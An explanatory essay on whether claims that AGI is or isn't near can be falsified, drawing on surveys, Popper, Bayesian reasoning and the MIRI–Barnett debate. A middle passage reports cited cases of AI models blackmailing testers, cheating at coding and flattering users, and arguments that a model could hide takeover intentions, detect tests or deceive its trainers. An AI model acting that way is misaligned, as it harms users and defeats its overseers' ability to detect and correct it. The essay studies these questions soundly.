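# Can the claim that AGI is not near ever be falsified, and why it matters for planning

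## What does it mean to say that AGI is near, and what would it take to refute it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. The word "general" distinguishes it from tools that do only one thing, such as a pocket calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic. Some researchers and company leaders expect AGI within a few years, and others expect it to take decades. A few think it is already here, a view that gained ground in September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that its new model Astra might qualify.

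The disagreement matters because preparing for AGI takes time and money, and how much to spend now depends partly on how soon it is coming. Time alone may not settle the dispute, partly because the two sides often mean different things by "AGI" and "near".

### What counts as AGI

The definition of AGI that companies and journalists quote most is probably the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system qualifies depends heavily on what "most" means, and the charter doesn't list which work counts. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses an even looser definition, "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

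Surveys need a more precise definition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Because the definition covers every other task, a machine that beat people at everything except wiring a house would not qualify.

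A lower bar is the ability of an ordinary person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces one version to a well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, where the bar is machines that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Müller and Bostrom called this high-level machine intelligence, the same label another well-known survey uses for machines that outperform people at every task.

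The last kind of definition is based on AI's effects on the world rather than on human ability. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who wrote early and influential essays on AI forecasting, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often quantify this change, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The system could have any design and need not resemble a human mind.

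These definitions also refer to different moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the day a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), the day people use it widely, and the day it measurably changes productivity or security. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. AI may spread much faster, since software travels over the internet. But a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no large effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

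A change in wording can move the forecast date by decades. In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They asked 774 when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which it called "full automation of labor". The combined forecast gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

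That is a gap of 69 years between two milestones that ought to be nearly the same. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain the gap. They suspect a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently when the same question is worded differently. They also list other possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation feel further off. Respondents may also have pictured employers actually replacing their workers, although the question was only about what machines could do. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe full automation of labour as requiring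 economic deployment, which the question's wording excludes.

The format of the question also affected the answers. Researchers who named the year by which there would be a 50% chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, while the probabilities other researchers gave for fixed years put the same point 34 years away. Since 2047 is an average over the two formats, it would be a mistake to treat it as the date the field believes in.

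Some shifts between definitions of AGI are more reasonable. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when machines would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people do for pay. The median forecast was a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. In that forecast, going from 90% to 99% takes another 25 years, which is plausible if the hardest tasks come last. A definition of AGI that requires most tasks could therefore be met a generation before one that requires almost all of them.

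A stricter human standard does not always come later than a world-effects standard, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of AI experts considered a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the relevant tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Multiplying the 80% and 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

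The same panel also forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by their impact. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance to the level that has agriculture as its example and 11% to the level above, which is reserved for events like the rise of humans. So they thought a change at least as large as agriculture's by 2040 (35%) was more likely than AGI by about the same date (20%). The comparison is rough, because the 35% comes from averages and the 20% from medians. Still, a person can consistently believe that AGI in this strict sense is not near and that within fifteen years AI has a fair chance of changing society as much as agriculture did.

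### How near is near

A claim that AGI is "near" needs to state the period it covers. In late 2026, the periods people give range from months to decades. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts think superintelligent AI, which would surpass people rather than match them, may arrive as soon as next year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast something narrower, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI ones. Kokotajlo's median was the middle of 2028.

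Two people who hold the same view can seem to disagree about whether AGI is near if they don't state a time horizon. The combined forecast reported by Grace and colleagues gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A researcher who believed that forecast in 2023 would tell a journalist asking about the next few years that AGI is not near, but would tell a student asking about a forty-year career that it is.

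A claim that AGI is near, or that it is not, also can't be refuted if it gives no time horizon. Someone who wrote in 2026 that AGI is near can repeat the claim in 2036 with equal confidence. If someone wrote in 2026 that AGI is not near and it arrives in 2032, they can reply that six years is a long time in this field.

A usable version of the near claim therefore has the form "a system that meets definition D will exist before the end of year Y", with D and Y specified. The not-near claim is its negation, with the same D and Y. Specifying only one of them is not enough. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and no definition. When 2027 ends, readers who disagree about what AGI is will disagree about whether he was right.

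Most careful forecasters also add a probability. OpenAI's charter, for example, commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The charter gives a time horizon, a probability and at least an attempt at a definition of AGI, though somebody would still have to judge the odds.

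### What counts as a refutation

Discussions of refutation usually start with the philosopher Karl Popper. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959; first published in German in 1934) proposed falsifiability as the criterion that separates empirical science from other kinds of thought: a statement is empirical only if some possible observation would contradict it. "It will rain here tomorrow" qualifies because a dry day would refute it, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because it is true whatever the weather. Popper wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say", and he thought that unfalsifiable statements, though not meaningless, give us no information about which world we live in.

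Whether a statement can be refuted depends on its logical form. One white raven refutes "all ravens are black", but no number of black ravens proves it, since the next one might be white. The reverse is true of "there are white ravens", which a single white raven would prove but no amount of fruitless searching can refute, because the bird may be somewhere nobody has looked. Popper called such statements decidable in one direction only. Another example, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is "unicorns exist", since failing to find a unicorn in one place leaves all the other places open.

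"AGI will arrive some day" has the same logical form as "there is a white raven". The arrival of AGI would prove it, but a century without AGI wouldn't refute it, because AGI could still arrive in the next. "AGI will never arrive" has the form of "all ravens are black". A single AGI would refute it, but no amount of waiting could prove it. For Popper, the difficulty comes from the lack of any limit in space or time. Adding a date to the claim gives the search an end, which is the logical reason for insisting on a horizon.

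Popper allowed that a claim that something exists can become testable when it is part of a larger theory. Chemists searched unsuccessfully for hafnium (element 72) until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. They then had something specific to look for, and failing to find it would have counted against the theory. Similarly, the claim that AGI will arrive some day can't be tested on its own, but a forecast based on an account of *how* AGI will come about may have consequences that people can check sooner.

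Popper also conceded that a determined defender can always escape refutation by adding a new assumption or changing a definition after the fact. He gives the example of lead, which he says melts at about 335°C. If someone treats that temperature as part of what "lead" means, then a metal that resembles lead in every other respect but melts at a different temperature is not lead, and no experiment can refute the statement. People can do the same with "AGI". A sceptic can decide that each new machine lacks the essential ingredient, and an enthusiast can loosen the definition until some machine meets it. Popper's remedy was a rule of method, under which people doing empirical science agree not to defend their claims this way. So whether a claim about AGI is falsifiable depends both on its wording and on how its holders respond to the evidence.

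### Evidence that shifts the odds

Many forecasts can't be falsified in Popper's sense because they are probabilities. If someone gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, neither its arrival nor its absence by then would contradict the forecast, though its arrival would be surprising.

The main alternative treats belief as a matter of degree. It takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman, and its central rule is short:

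odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The observation is strong evidence for the hypothesis if the ratio is well above 1, strong evidence against it if the ratio is well below 1, and no evidence either way if the ratio is 1.

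Suppose you think there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that your neighbours are on holiday. Then you notice that their car is gone. The car would be gone 90% of the time if they were on holiday and 30% of the time if they were not, because they drive to work. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%, so the missing car is evidence that they are away but does not prove it.

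If the car had been in the drive, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, and your 20% would have dropped to about 3%. Whenever one outcome of looking would raise your confidence, the other always lowers it, though perhaps only slightly. Likewise, someone who would take an AI system running a research project unaided as a sign that AGI is near has to count the continued absence of such a system as a sign, maybe a weak one, that it is not.

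Popper's refutation is the extreme case of this scheme. If an observation is impossible under a hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is zero, so a single such observation reduces the hypothesis's odds to zero. Popper himself would not have welcomed this account, because he thought the difficulties of reasoning from past experience to general conclusions were insurmountable, and he feared the same was true of the popular view that such reasoning can at least make a conclusion probable.

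Bayesians also have the more practical problem of where to get their numbers. For the neighbours' car, you could in principle keep a diary for a year and count. There is no such record of what happens before a civilisation builds AGI, and Sarma and colleagues observe that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's calibration against. Two people can therefore assign different likelihood ratios to the same new model, and their estimates can diverge without either making an arithmetic mistake.

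Only the arrival of AGI can conclusively refute the claim that it is distant, and by then it is too late to start preparations that take years. A date that passes without AGI can refute the claim that it is near, but only if the person making the claim named the date and said what would count as AGI. Governments, laboratories and researchers have to make decisions before either kind of proof is available. They need to know whether anything they could observe beforehand should change a reasonable person's mind, by how much, and what to do if the evidence stays too weak to settle the matter.

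## Which versions of the claim can be refuted, and when would the refutation come?

People who argue about AGI usually make looser claims than "a system that meets definition D will exist before the end of year Y", and some of these can be tested against evidence much sooner than others.

A *dated* claim names a deadline. Nathan Benaich's "AGI 2027" would be a dated claim that AGI is near if he had defined AGI. On the other side, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. In their 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay that set out this view, they recount being asked what the world would look like in 2027 by supporters of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor answered "pretty much like the world in 2025".

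A *rolling* claim has an end date that moves later each time the claim is repeated. Vasco Grilo, who offers to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, made a claim that could easily become one. In the comments under his repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), he put the chance that a single person or AI would come to outpower everyone else "in the next 10 years" below 0.001%. If he says this once, in 2026, the ten years end in 2036, but each year he repeats it, the end date moves a year later.

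Narayanan and Kapoor also make an *undated* claim, that AI researchers are "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better versions of itself. The survey by Grace and colleagues includes a *probabilistic* claim, a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. The last form, *causal*, is about what a kind of system can or can't lead to. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement will produce superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems themselves.

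| Form | Example | What would refute it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated, near | Benaich: "AGI 2027" | A 2027 that ends without AGI, on a definition he hasn't given | At the end of 2027 |
| Dated, not near | Narayanan and Kapoor: 2027 will look much like 2025 | A world that AI has visibly transformed | Any day before the end of 2027 |
| Rolling | Grilo: below 0.001% "in the next 10 years" | Strictly nothing, because it is also a probability, but one agent outpowering everyone else would come close | By 2036 if he says it once, and only at the event itself if he keeps renewing it |
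| Undated | Narayanan and Kapoor: "nowhere close" to self-improvement | Strictly nothing, though self-improvement a year later would be embarrassing | No fixed time |
| Probabilistic | Grace and colleagues: 10% chance by 2027 | No single event | Never, strictly |
| Causal | Narayanan and Kapoor: self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence | A self-improving system that gets there | On arrival, or sooner if the claim rules out some earlier step |

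Rolling claims are the most deceptive of these, because each statement seems to set a date. Suppose someone says every January that AGI is at least ten years off, and AGI arrives in 2040. Their statements up to 2030 were correct and the later ones were wrong. But on the day before AGI arrives, their record still looks perfect, because every statement whose ten years have run out has come true and the false ones are all still pending. Someone who says every January that AGI will come within five years has the opposite problem, with a string of failures and then a few successes at the end. Neither record is much evidence of who is right now, so it is better to date each statement separately.

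AGI can arrive without refuting a causal claim. If someone says that language models can't become AGI, and AGI comes from some other design, they were right about language models but may still have been badly wrong about the date. Causal claims can also lose credibility long before AGI arrives. In the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* on the forum LessWrong, a critic recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, once expected AGI to come from a self-improving program written by a small group, and had mocked the neural-network approach. Today's leading systems are large neural networks, which is strong evidence against the route Yudkowsky reportedly expected, but not against the claim that AGI is coming.

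### Equally testable, but at different times and costs

Once both sides agree on a definition of AGI and a year, the claim that AGI is near and the claim that it is not near contradict each other. Any evidence that refutes one proves the other, so neither is more scientific. There may be good reasons to call "AGI by 2030" speculation and "no AGI by 2030" the sober default, but testability isn't one of them. The two sides differ in testability only when there is no deadline, because a single AGI would refute "AGI will never arrive" but no amount of waiting could prove it.

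The two claims can fail at different times. "AGI by 2030" can fail only at the end of 2030, because AGI could still arrive until then. "No AGI by 2030" can fail on any day before that and is in that sense more exposed to refutation, but the refutation would come only once AGI exists.

The timing of the refutation matters because preparation has a lead time, the period between deciding to do something and having it work. Suppose a safety standard takes five years to write, agree and enforce, and AGI arrives in 2031. Work on the standard would have to start in 2026, five years before the claim "no AGI before 2032" would be refuted. In general, if AGI arrives in year T and preparation takes L years, people have to start by T − L, but the refutation comes only at T, so anyone who waits for it starts L years late.

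When the near claim fails, people have usually spent money and attention too early, and they can redirect both.

The same problem arises when people try to bet. Grilo wanted someone to bet against, and a commenter whose median was near 2035 pointed out that winning a conventional bet would be worthless to them, because by then humanity would be dead or have unlimited abundance. So they discussed a bet in which Grilo would pay $1,000 immediately and get back $2,000, scaled up by the growth of global stocks, if the upheaval hadn't come by the end of 2034. They hadn't settled the numbers, and Grilo put the risk of never being repaid, for ordinary reasons, at around 25%. Someone who expects AGI soon needs the money before it arrives, just as a government needs its safety standard before then.

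If a claim that AGI is near turns out to be false, the harm depends on what people did because of it. Writing a standard early wastes little. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky helped to found, wants to halt the development of advanced AI. Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, argued in the same LessWrong discussion that a halt would do great harm. He expects AGI to bring a large fall in mortality and a huge rise in living standards, and thinks that most people alive today would otherwise die in a much poorer world. If he is right, stopping AI research over a danger that wasn't close, or wasn't real, would be a serious mistake. Wrongly predicting that AGI is near is therefore most clearly less harmful than wrongly predicting that it isn't when the preparations are modest, reversible or useful anyway.

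### Why one event can't refute a probability

Suppose Ann gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and Ben gives it 50%, on the same definition. Neither forecast rules out either outcome, so neither person can be strictly wrong, but the outcome is still evidence about which of them to believe. If AGI arrives by then, the likelihood ratio is 50 to 5, or 10 to 1 in Ben's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 95 to 50, or 1.9 to 1 in Ann's favour. Someone who initially trusted them equally would become about 91% confident in Ben in the first case, but only about 66% confident in Ann in the second.

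The imbalance grows as the lower probability shrinks. Suppose a rival gives 1% to the same event for which Grilo's bound is 0.001%. If the event happens, the evidence favours the rival by at least 1,000 to 1. If ten years pass without it, the evidence favours Grilo by only about 1.01 to 1, so a quiet decade would do very little to show that his figure was better. Grilo calls the bound a guess that he endorses, and says that someone can be very unsure of a probability and still sure that it is tiny. A commenter who disagreed with him found that much confidence "pretty wild" in a field that is changing so fast.

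Popper ran into this problem with probability statements in physics. He proposed another rule of method, that scientists can agree to treat extremely improbable outcomes as if the theory had forbidden them. Under that rule, Grilo's claim is falsifiable in practice but a 10% forecast is not.

We can also test most forecasters by looking at many of their forecasts together. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, who assign 17% to various events and see those events happen about 17% of the time. This tests a forecaster's general policy rather than any single estimate. AGI will arrive for the first time only once, so a good record on elections and ceasefires is at best indirect evidence that someone's 17% for AGI deserves trust.

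### Is unfalsifiability a fault in one theory or a tie between two?

Critics often say that the whole theory behind a forecast is unfalsifiable and that this is a reason to reject it, which goes further than saying the forecast is hard to check. The most useful argument about what that charge means took place in 2024. It concerned whether AI will kill everyone, but the same logic applies to timelines.

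MIRI (2024) explained in May of that year how it would campaign, having put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Barnett replied in the LessWrong discussion that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of catastrophe this century above 80% unless the world paused AI, while he put it below 20%. He complained that they rarely made novel predictions about what would happen *before* the catastrophe, which made their theories "appear unfalsifiable". He thought a model good enough to justify such confidence about catastrophe should also yield some predictions that others could check beforehand.

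Barnett knew Yudkowsky's answer, that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them, and called it a cop-out. Other commenters defended it with examples. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though you can't say exactly when. You can predict that a strong chess program will beat you without knowing which moves it will make.

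These examples show that Yudkowsky's principle is sometimes right. But physicists trust the prediction about the atom because they have watched enormous numbers of other atoms decay. Barnett similarly argued that chemists can predict the end states of reactions because they have both theory and experiment to go on, and he had seen no comparable argument for AGI. A theory of the endpoint should usually predict something about what happens in between, though not everything. As another commenter pointed out, an astronomer who says an asteroid will hit the Earth ought to be able to say where it will appear in the sky next month, even without knowing its colour.

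Daniel Kokotajlo then asked Barnett whether he would make the same complaints about him. Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years, and he would not tend to call Kokotajlo's views "unfalsifiable". This complicates the charge against MIRI, since Kokotajlo considered his views on AGI similar to MIRI's but less extreme. It suggests that part of the problem lay in how MIRI presented its theory. Some of Kokotajlo's predictions have since been tested. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about almost everything, found the predictions about technology in his 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like "eerily accurate". They thought its predictions about social effects were wrong even in direction, and say that he graciously conceded this.

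After talking with Barnett in person, Kokotajlo posted a summary of his own position. He argued that falsifiability "is a symmetric two-place relation". Calling theory X unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that X and its rival Y make the same predictions, in which case Y is equally unfalsifiable. In his view, a critic who concludes "therefore not X" is misusing the idea, and should instead say that they find Y more plausible to begin with and don't expect any evidence to change their mind. Kokotajlo thought falsifiability was still useful for judging *people*, by asking whether they look for predictions on which they differ from others and then bet on them. On that measure, he thought MIRI did better than the average intellectual, but not as well as some others worried about AI.

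Martin Randall, another commenter, answered that falsifiability is not symmetric. His example was the pair of claims "Jesus will come again" and "Jesus will not come again". If Jesus returns tomorrow, the second claim is refuted, but if he doesn't, neither is. Randall said that Barnett had used the word in its standard sense, and that "indistinguishable" is the better word for two theories that predict exactly the same things. Kokotajlo accepted that Barnett's usage was standard, but replied that each day without a return is slight evidence against the first claim. He added that on the strict definition even the leading theories of cosmology would be unfalsifiable, because they allow a tiny chance of any experience.

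Randall and Kokotajlo were each right about what they were defining. Randall's example is a claim with no deadline, and the asymmetry he describes disappears when someone adds one. Kokotajlo's relation is more useful for the years before the deadline. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2030, another expects it in 2045, and they agree on every detail of 2027 and 2028. Nothing that happens in those two years can favor one forecast over the other. It would be odd for the second forecaster to treat this as a weakness in the first one's view, because both forecasts share it.

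Evidence can also favor a theory over one rival but not over another. Kokotajlo complained that MIRI had said AGI was coming and would kill everyone, while most people said it wasn't coming and wouldn't kill everyone. In his compressed account, those people granted that AGI was coming as evidence accumulated, then called the rest of MIRI's theory unfalsifiable. Randall had gone back to MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and found that no failure could refute the predictions he could extract from it, such as that an AI could be charismatic or could prove the Riemann hypothesis. For example, an AI without charisma in 2025 would not have shown that a charismatic AI was impossible.

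But a tie doesn't justify high confidence in either theory. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, pointed out that MIRI seemed to have grown more confident over the years. If observations caused that, different observations would have made MIRI less confident, so its theory must have made predictions after all. If no observation could have lowered MIRI's confidence, none should have raised it. Someone objected that mathematicians learn without observing anything. Turner agreed that reasoning alone can change a belief, but his point was about evidence. The same test applies to views about timelines.

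### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett renewed his criticism in November 2025, when he and his Mechanize co-founders, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, challenged *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The three had a stake in the argument, since their critics say that Mechanize's work will destroy the world. The book argues that AI trained by anything like current methods will have alien preferences, and that once it is more powerful than people it will kill them all as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

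Barnett and colleagues asked for a theory with some support from existing AI systems. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing murderous superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory of how AI training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none that anyone can test on earlier systems. They also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee language models and then explaining each new finding as compatible with what the two had always thought.

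Yudkowsky and Soares offer as some evidence cases of AI models blackmailing people in tests, cheating at coding and flattering users into delusion, which they say a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are all recognisably human, and rare. Yudkowsky and Soares discount the friendliness of most chatbots because companies trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office.

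Counting misbehaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence can be legitimate. Suppose a certain kind of blackmail had a 30% chance of showing up by now if the alien-drives theory is true, and a 3% chance if it is false. Seeing it multiplies the odds of the theory by 10, while not seeing it multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.97, or about 0.72. The absence of blackmail is much weaker evidence than its presence, but it still lowers the odds. So if Yudkowsky and Soares would have cited the blackmail as support, they should also have counted its absence as slight evidence against the theory.

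S.K., who replied to the essay paragraph by paragraph on LessWrong, argued that good behaviour might be weak evidence. No current AI could survive without people or take over from them, so an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying yet, and the leading models can probably tell when someone is testing them. S.K. also disputed that every odd behaviour is human, citing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a fixation on spirals. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Grilo had reposted the essay, defended arguments that don't rest on experiments. The commenter said that if people can already describe a strategy by which a model could deceive its trainers, that is enough reason to worry that a more capable model might use it, even if today's models can't.

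These replies give a reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't support near-certainty. S.K.'s main point partly concedes the charge, because it means that a dangerous AI and a safe one would look much the same for now. Kokotajlo described this kind of tie, and it weakens both sides. Barnett and colleagues believe that AI will pass through a long period in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, so that people can notice problems and fix them, as they did with cars and planes. Harmful behaviour that came back after every attempt to fix it would be fairly early evidence against this view. A sudden jump from harmless to uncontrollable would refute it, but by then nobody could use the lesson.

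The claim in the book's title has no date. Someone could accept it fully and still think AGI is fifty years away, so even if Barnett and colleagues won the argument completely, that would have no bearing on whether AGI is near.

### What does "normal technology" rule out?

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a milder version of the same problem in their own thesis. They reduce it to the causal claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so society has many chances to shape the result. They write that this makes the thesis "almost tautological" in many readers' minds. They take this as a sign that the claim is weak and widely accepted, but think it is worth stating because people who expect superintelligence soon deny it. They also note that two opposed worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

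If Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is not a tautology, it must rule something out. News about capabilities, which dominates most arguments about timelines, is barely evidence for or against it. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and the model disappointed many people, interest in their essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this strange, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. By their reasoning, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. In Bayesian terms, they give nearly every model release a likelihood ratio of about 1.

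Evidence about how fast AI spreads could count against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology. They planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing AI agents, into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They say that reaching those thresholds would make their claims about barriers outside the technology much harder to defend. If agents reached the threshold in legal work, say, and law firms reorganised around them within months, it would be hard to call that normal. In 2025 they thought the evidence favoured them, since fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after the models' release. But they noticed that both camps were growing more certain of their own views as the data came in, which suggests that the two had never agreed in advance on what fast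 adoption would look like.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two sharper predictions, neither with a deadline. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Each is a universal claim, like "all ravens are black", so one well-run contest could refute it, possibly years before AGI. But the result could be disputed, because they allow the human teams "simple automated tools" and think that advances in AI will often improve the human side too. The more help the humans get, the harder it is for the AI to win, so both sides of the debate would need to agree before the contest on what counts as a simple tool.

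Self-improvement is a less clear-cut test. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the main text that their thesis holds even if AI learns to improve itself. In a footnote, they admit that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. The two statements are compatible, because an observation can make a theory less likely without refuting it, but readers who see only the main text would think that self-improvement couldn't count against the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and the prescriptive part can be bad advice but can't be false.

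They argue that the concept of AGI is so imprecise that we won't necessarily know whether someone has built it, even after the fact. If they are right, a claim that AGI won't arrive before a given date could go unrefuted even if AGI did arrive before then, unless there was an agreed definition to judge it by.

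## How much does each year without AGI tell us?

Each year that ends without AGI is evidence for the people who said it wasn't near, but usually weaker evidence than they think. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the other side thought AGI was to arrive that year.

Take two hypotheses, Near and Far. On Near, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. On Far, the chance is 2%. Statisticians call this yearly chance the hazard rate. If Near is true, the first year passes without AGI 80% of the time, and if Far is true, 98% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a quiet year is 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82. Because the hazard rates stay the same, every further quiet year multiplies the odds by the same number. For someone who starts out undecided between the two:

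odds of Near to Far after t quiet years = (0.80 / 0.98)^t

| Quiet years | Probability of Near | Chance of AGI in the coming year | Average further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% | 28 years |
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 30 years |
| 3 | 35% | 8% | 34 years |
| 5 | 27% | 7% | 38 years |
| 10 | 12% | 4% | 45 years |

The last two columns average over both hypotheses, weighted by how probable each still is.

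If AGI arrived in the first year instead, the likelihood ratio would be 0.20 / 0.02, or 10 to 1 for Near. It would take about twelve quiet years to move the odds as far in the other direction. If AGI came in the twelfth year, after eleven quiet ones, the two effects would almost cancel, and the observer would be back near even odds on which rate was correct.

The evidence is this strong only because the rates under Near and Far are so different. With rates of 5% and 2% a year, ten years without AGI would lower the undecided person's probability for Near only from 50% to 42%. Many real disagreements about AGI are closer to this case.

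### When "still ten years away" is honest

Sceptics often point out that AGI always seems to be ten years away. Repeating that forecast every year can be a sign of bad faith, but it can also be what an honest forecaster should do.

If you roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 20, the average wait is 20 rolls. You have to roll once, and 95% of the time you miss and are back where you started, so the average wait W satisfies W = 1 + 0.95W, which gives W = 20. This holds however many times you have already missed. After thirty misses, which happen to about one player in five, the average wait is still 20 more rolls. In the same way, someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year should say every January that the average wait is ten more years.

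Nobody knows the yearly chance of AGI the way we know the odds of a die, so a run of years without AGI should lower our estimate of that chance. In the table, the average wait grows from 28 years to 45 over a decade without AGI, even though the yearly chances under Near and Far stay fixed. Anyone who has said "ten years" for twenty years must therefore either have been certain of the yearly chance all along, which is hard to defend, or have seen other evidence that AGI was getting closer, which they should be able to describe.

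"Still ten years away" is also an evasion if the original ten years came from an estimate of the remaining work. A builder who promises a house in three months, and a month later still says three months, can't compare the delay to waiting for a die to land on a given number, because a month of the work should be done. A forecaster who reasoned in 2016 that AGI needed three breakthroughs, each taking about three years, is in the same position and should explain which breakthroughs have happened and which haven't.

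### Estimating the rate from the failures

When we can't count the die's sides, one option is to estimate the rate from the misses. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. His rule of succession gives (N + 1) / (N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

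In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He counted each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, as a failed attempt. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of another failure was 65/66 the next year, 66/67 the year after that, and so on. Multiplied together, the sixteen fractions for 2021 to 2036 cancel to 65/81, which gives about an 80% chance of no AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance of AGI.

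Davidson thought this figure was much too high because Laplace's rule, applied at the start of the field in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on how time is divided, since counting each month as an attempt raises the 91% to 99%. He therefore replaced the starting 50% with a much lower first-year chance, based on comparisons with other things people have tried to do. Ambitious scientific projects in his sample took a median of 75 years to succeed, but he had picked successful ones. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in each year of research. He settled on a first-year chance of 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and called all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

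With a first-year chance of 1 in N and n failed years so far, the chance of success within the next m years comes to:

m / (N + n + m − 1)

For N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, that is 16/379, or about 4% by 2036.

The result also depends on when we start counting failures. Davidson tried several dates: 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable; 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning as a system of symbols; and 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work.

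| Start of the attempts | First-year chance 1 in 50 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
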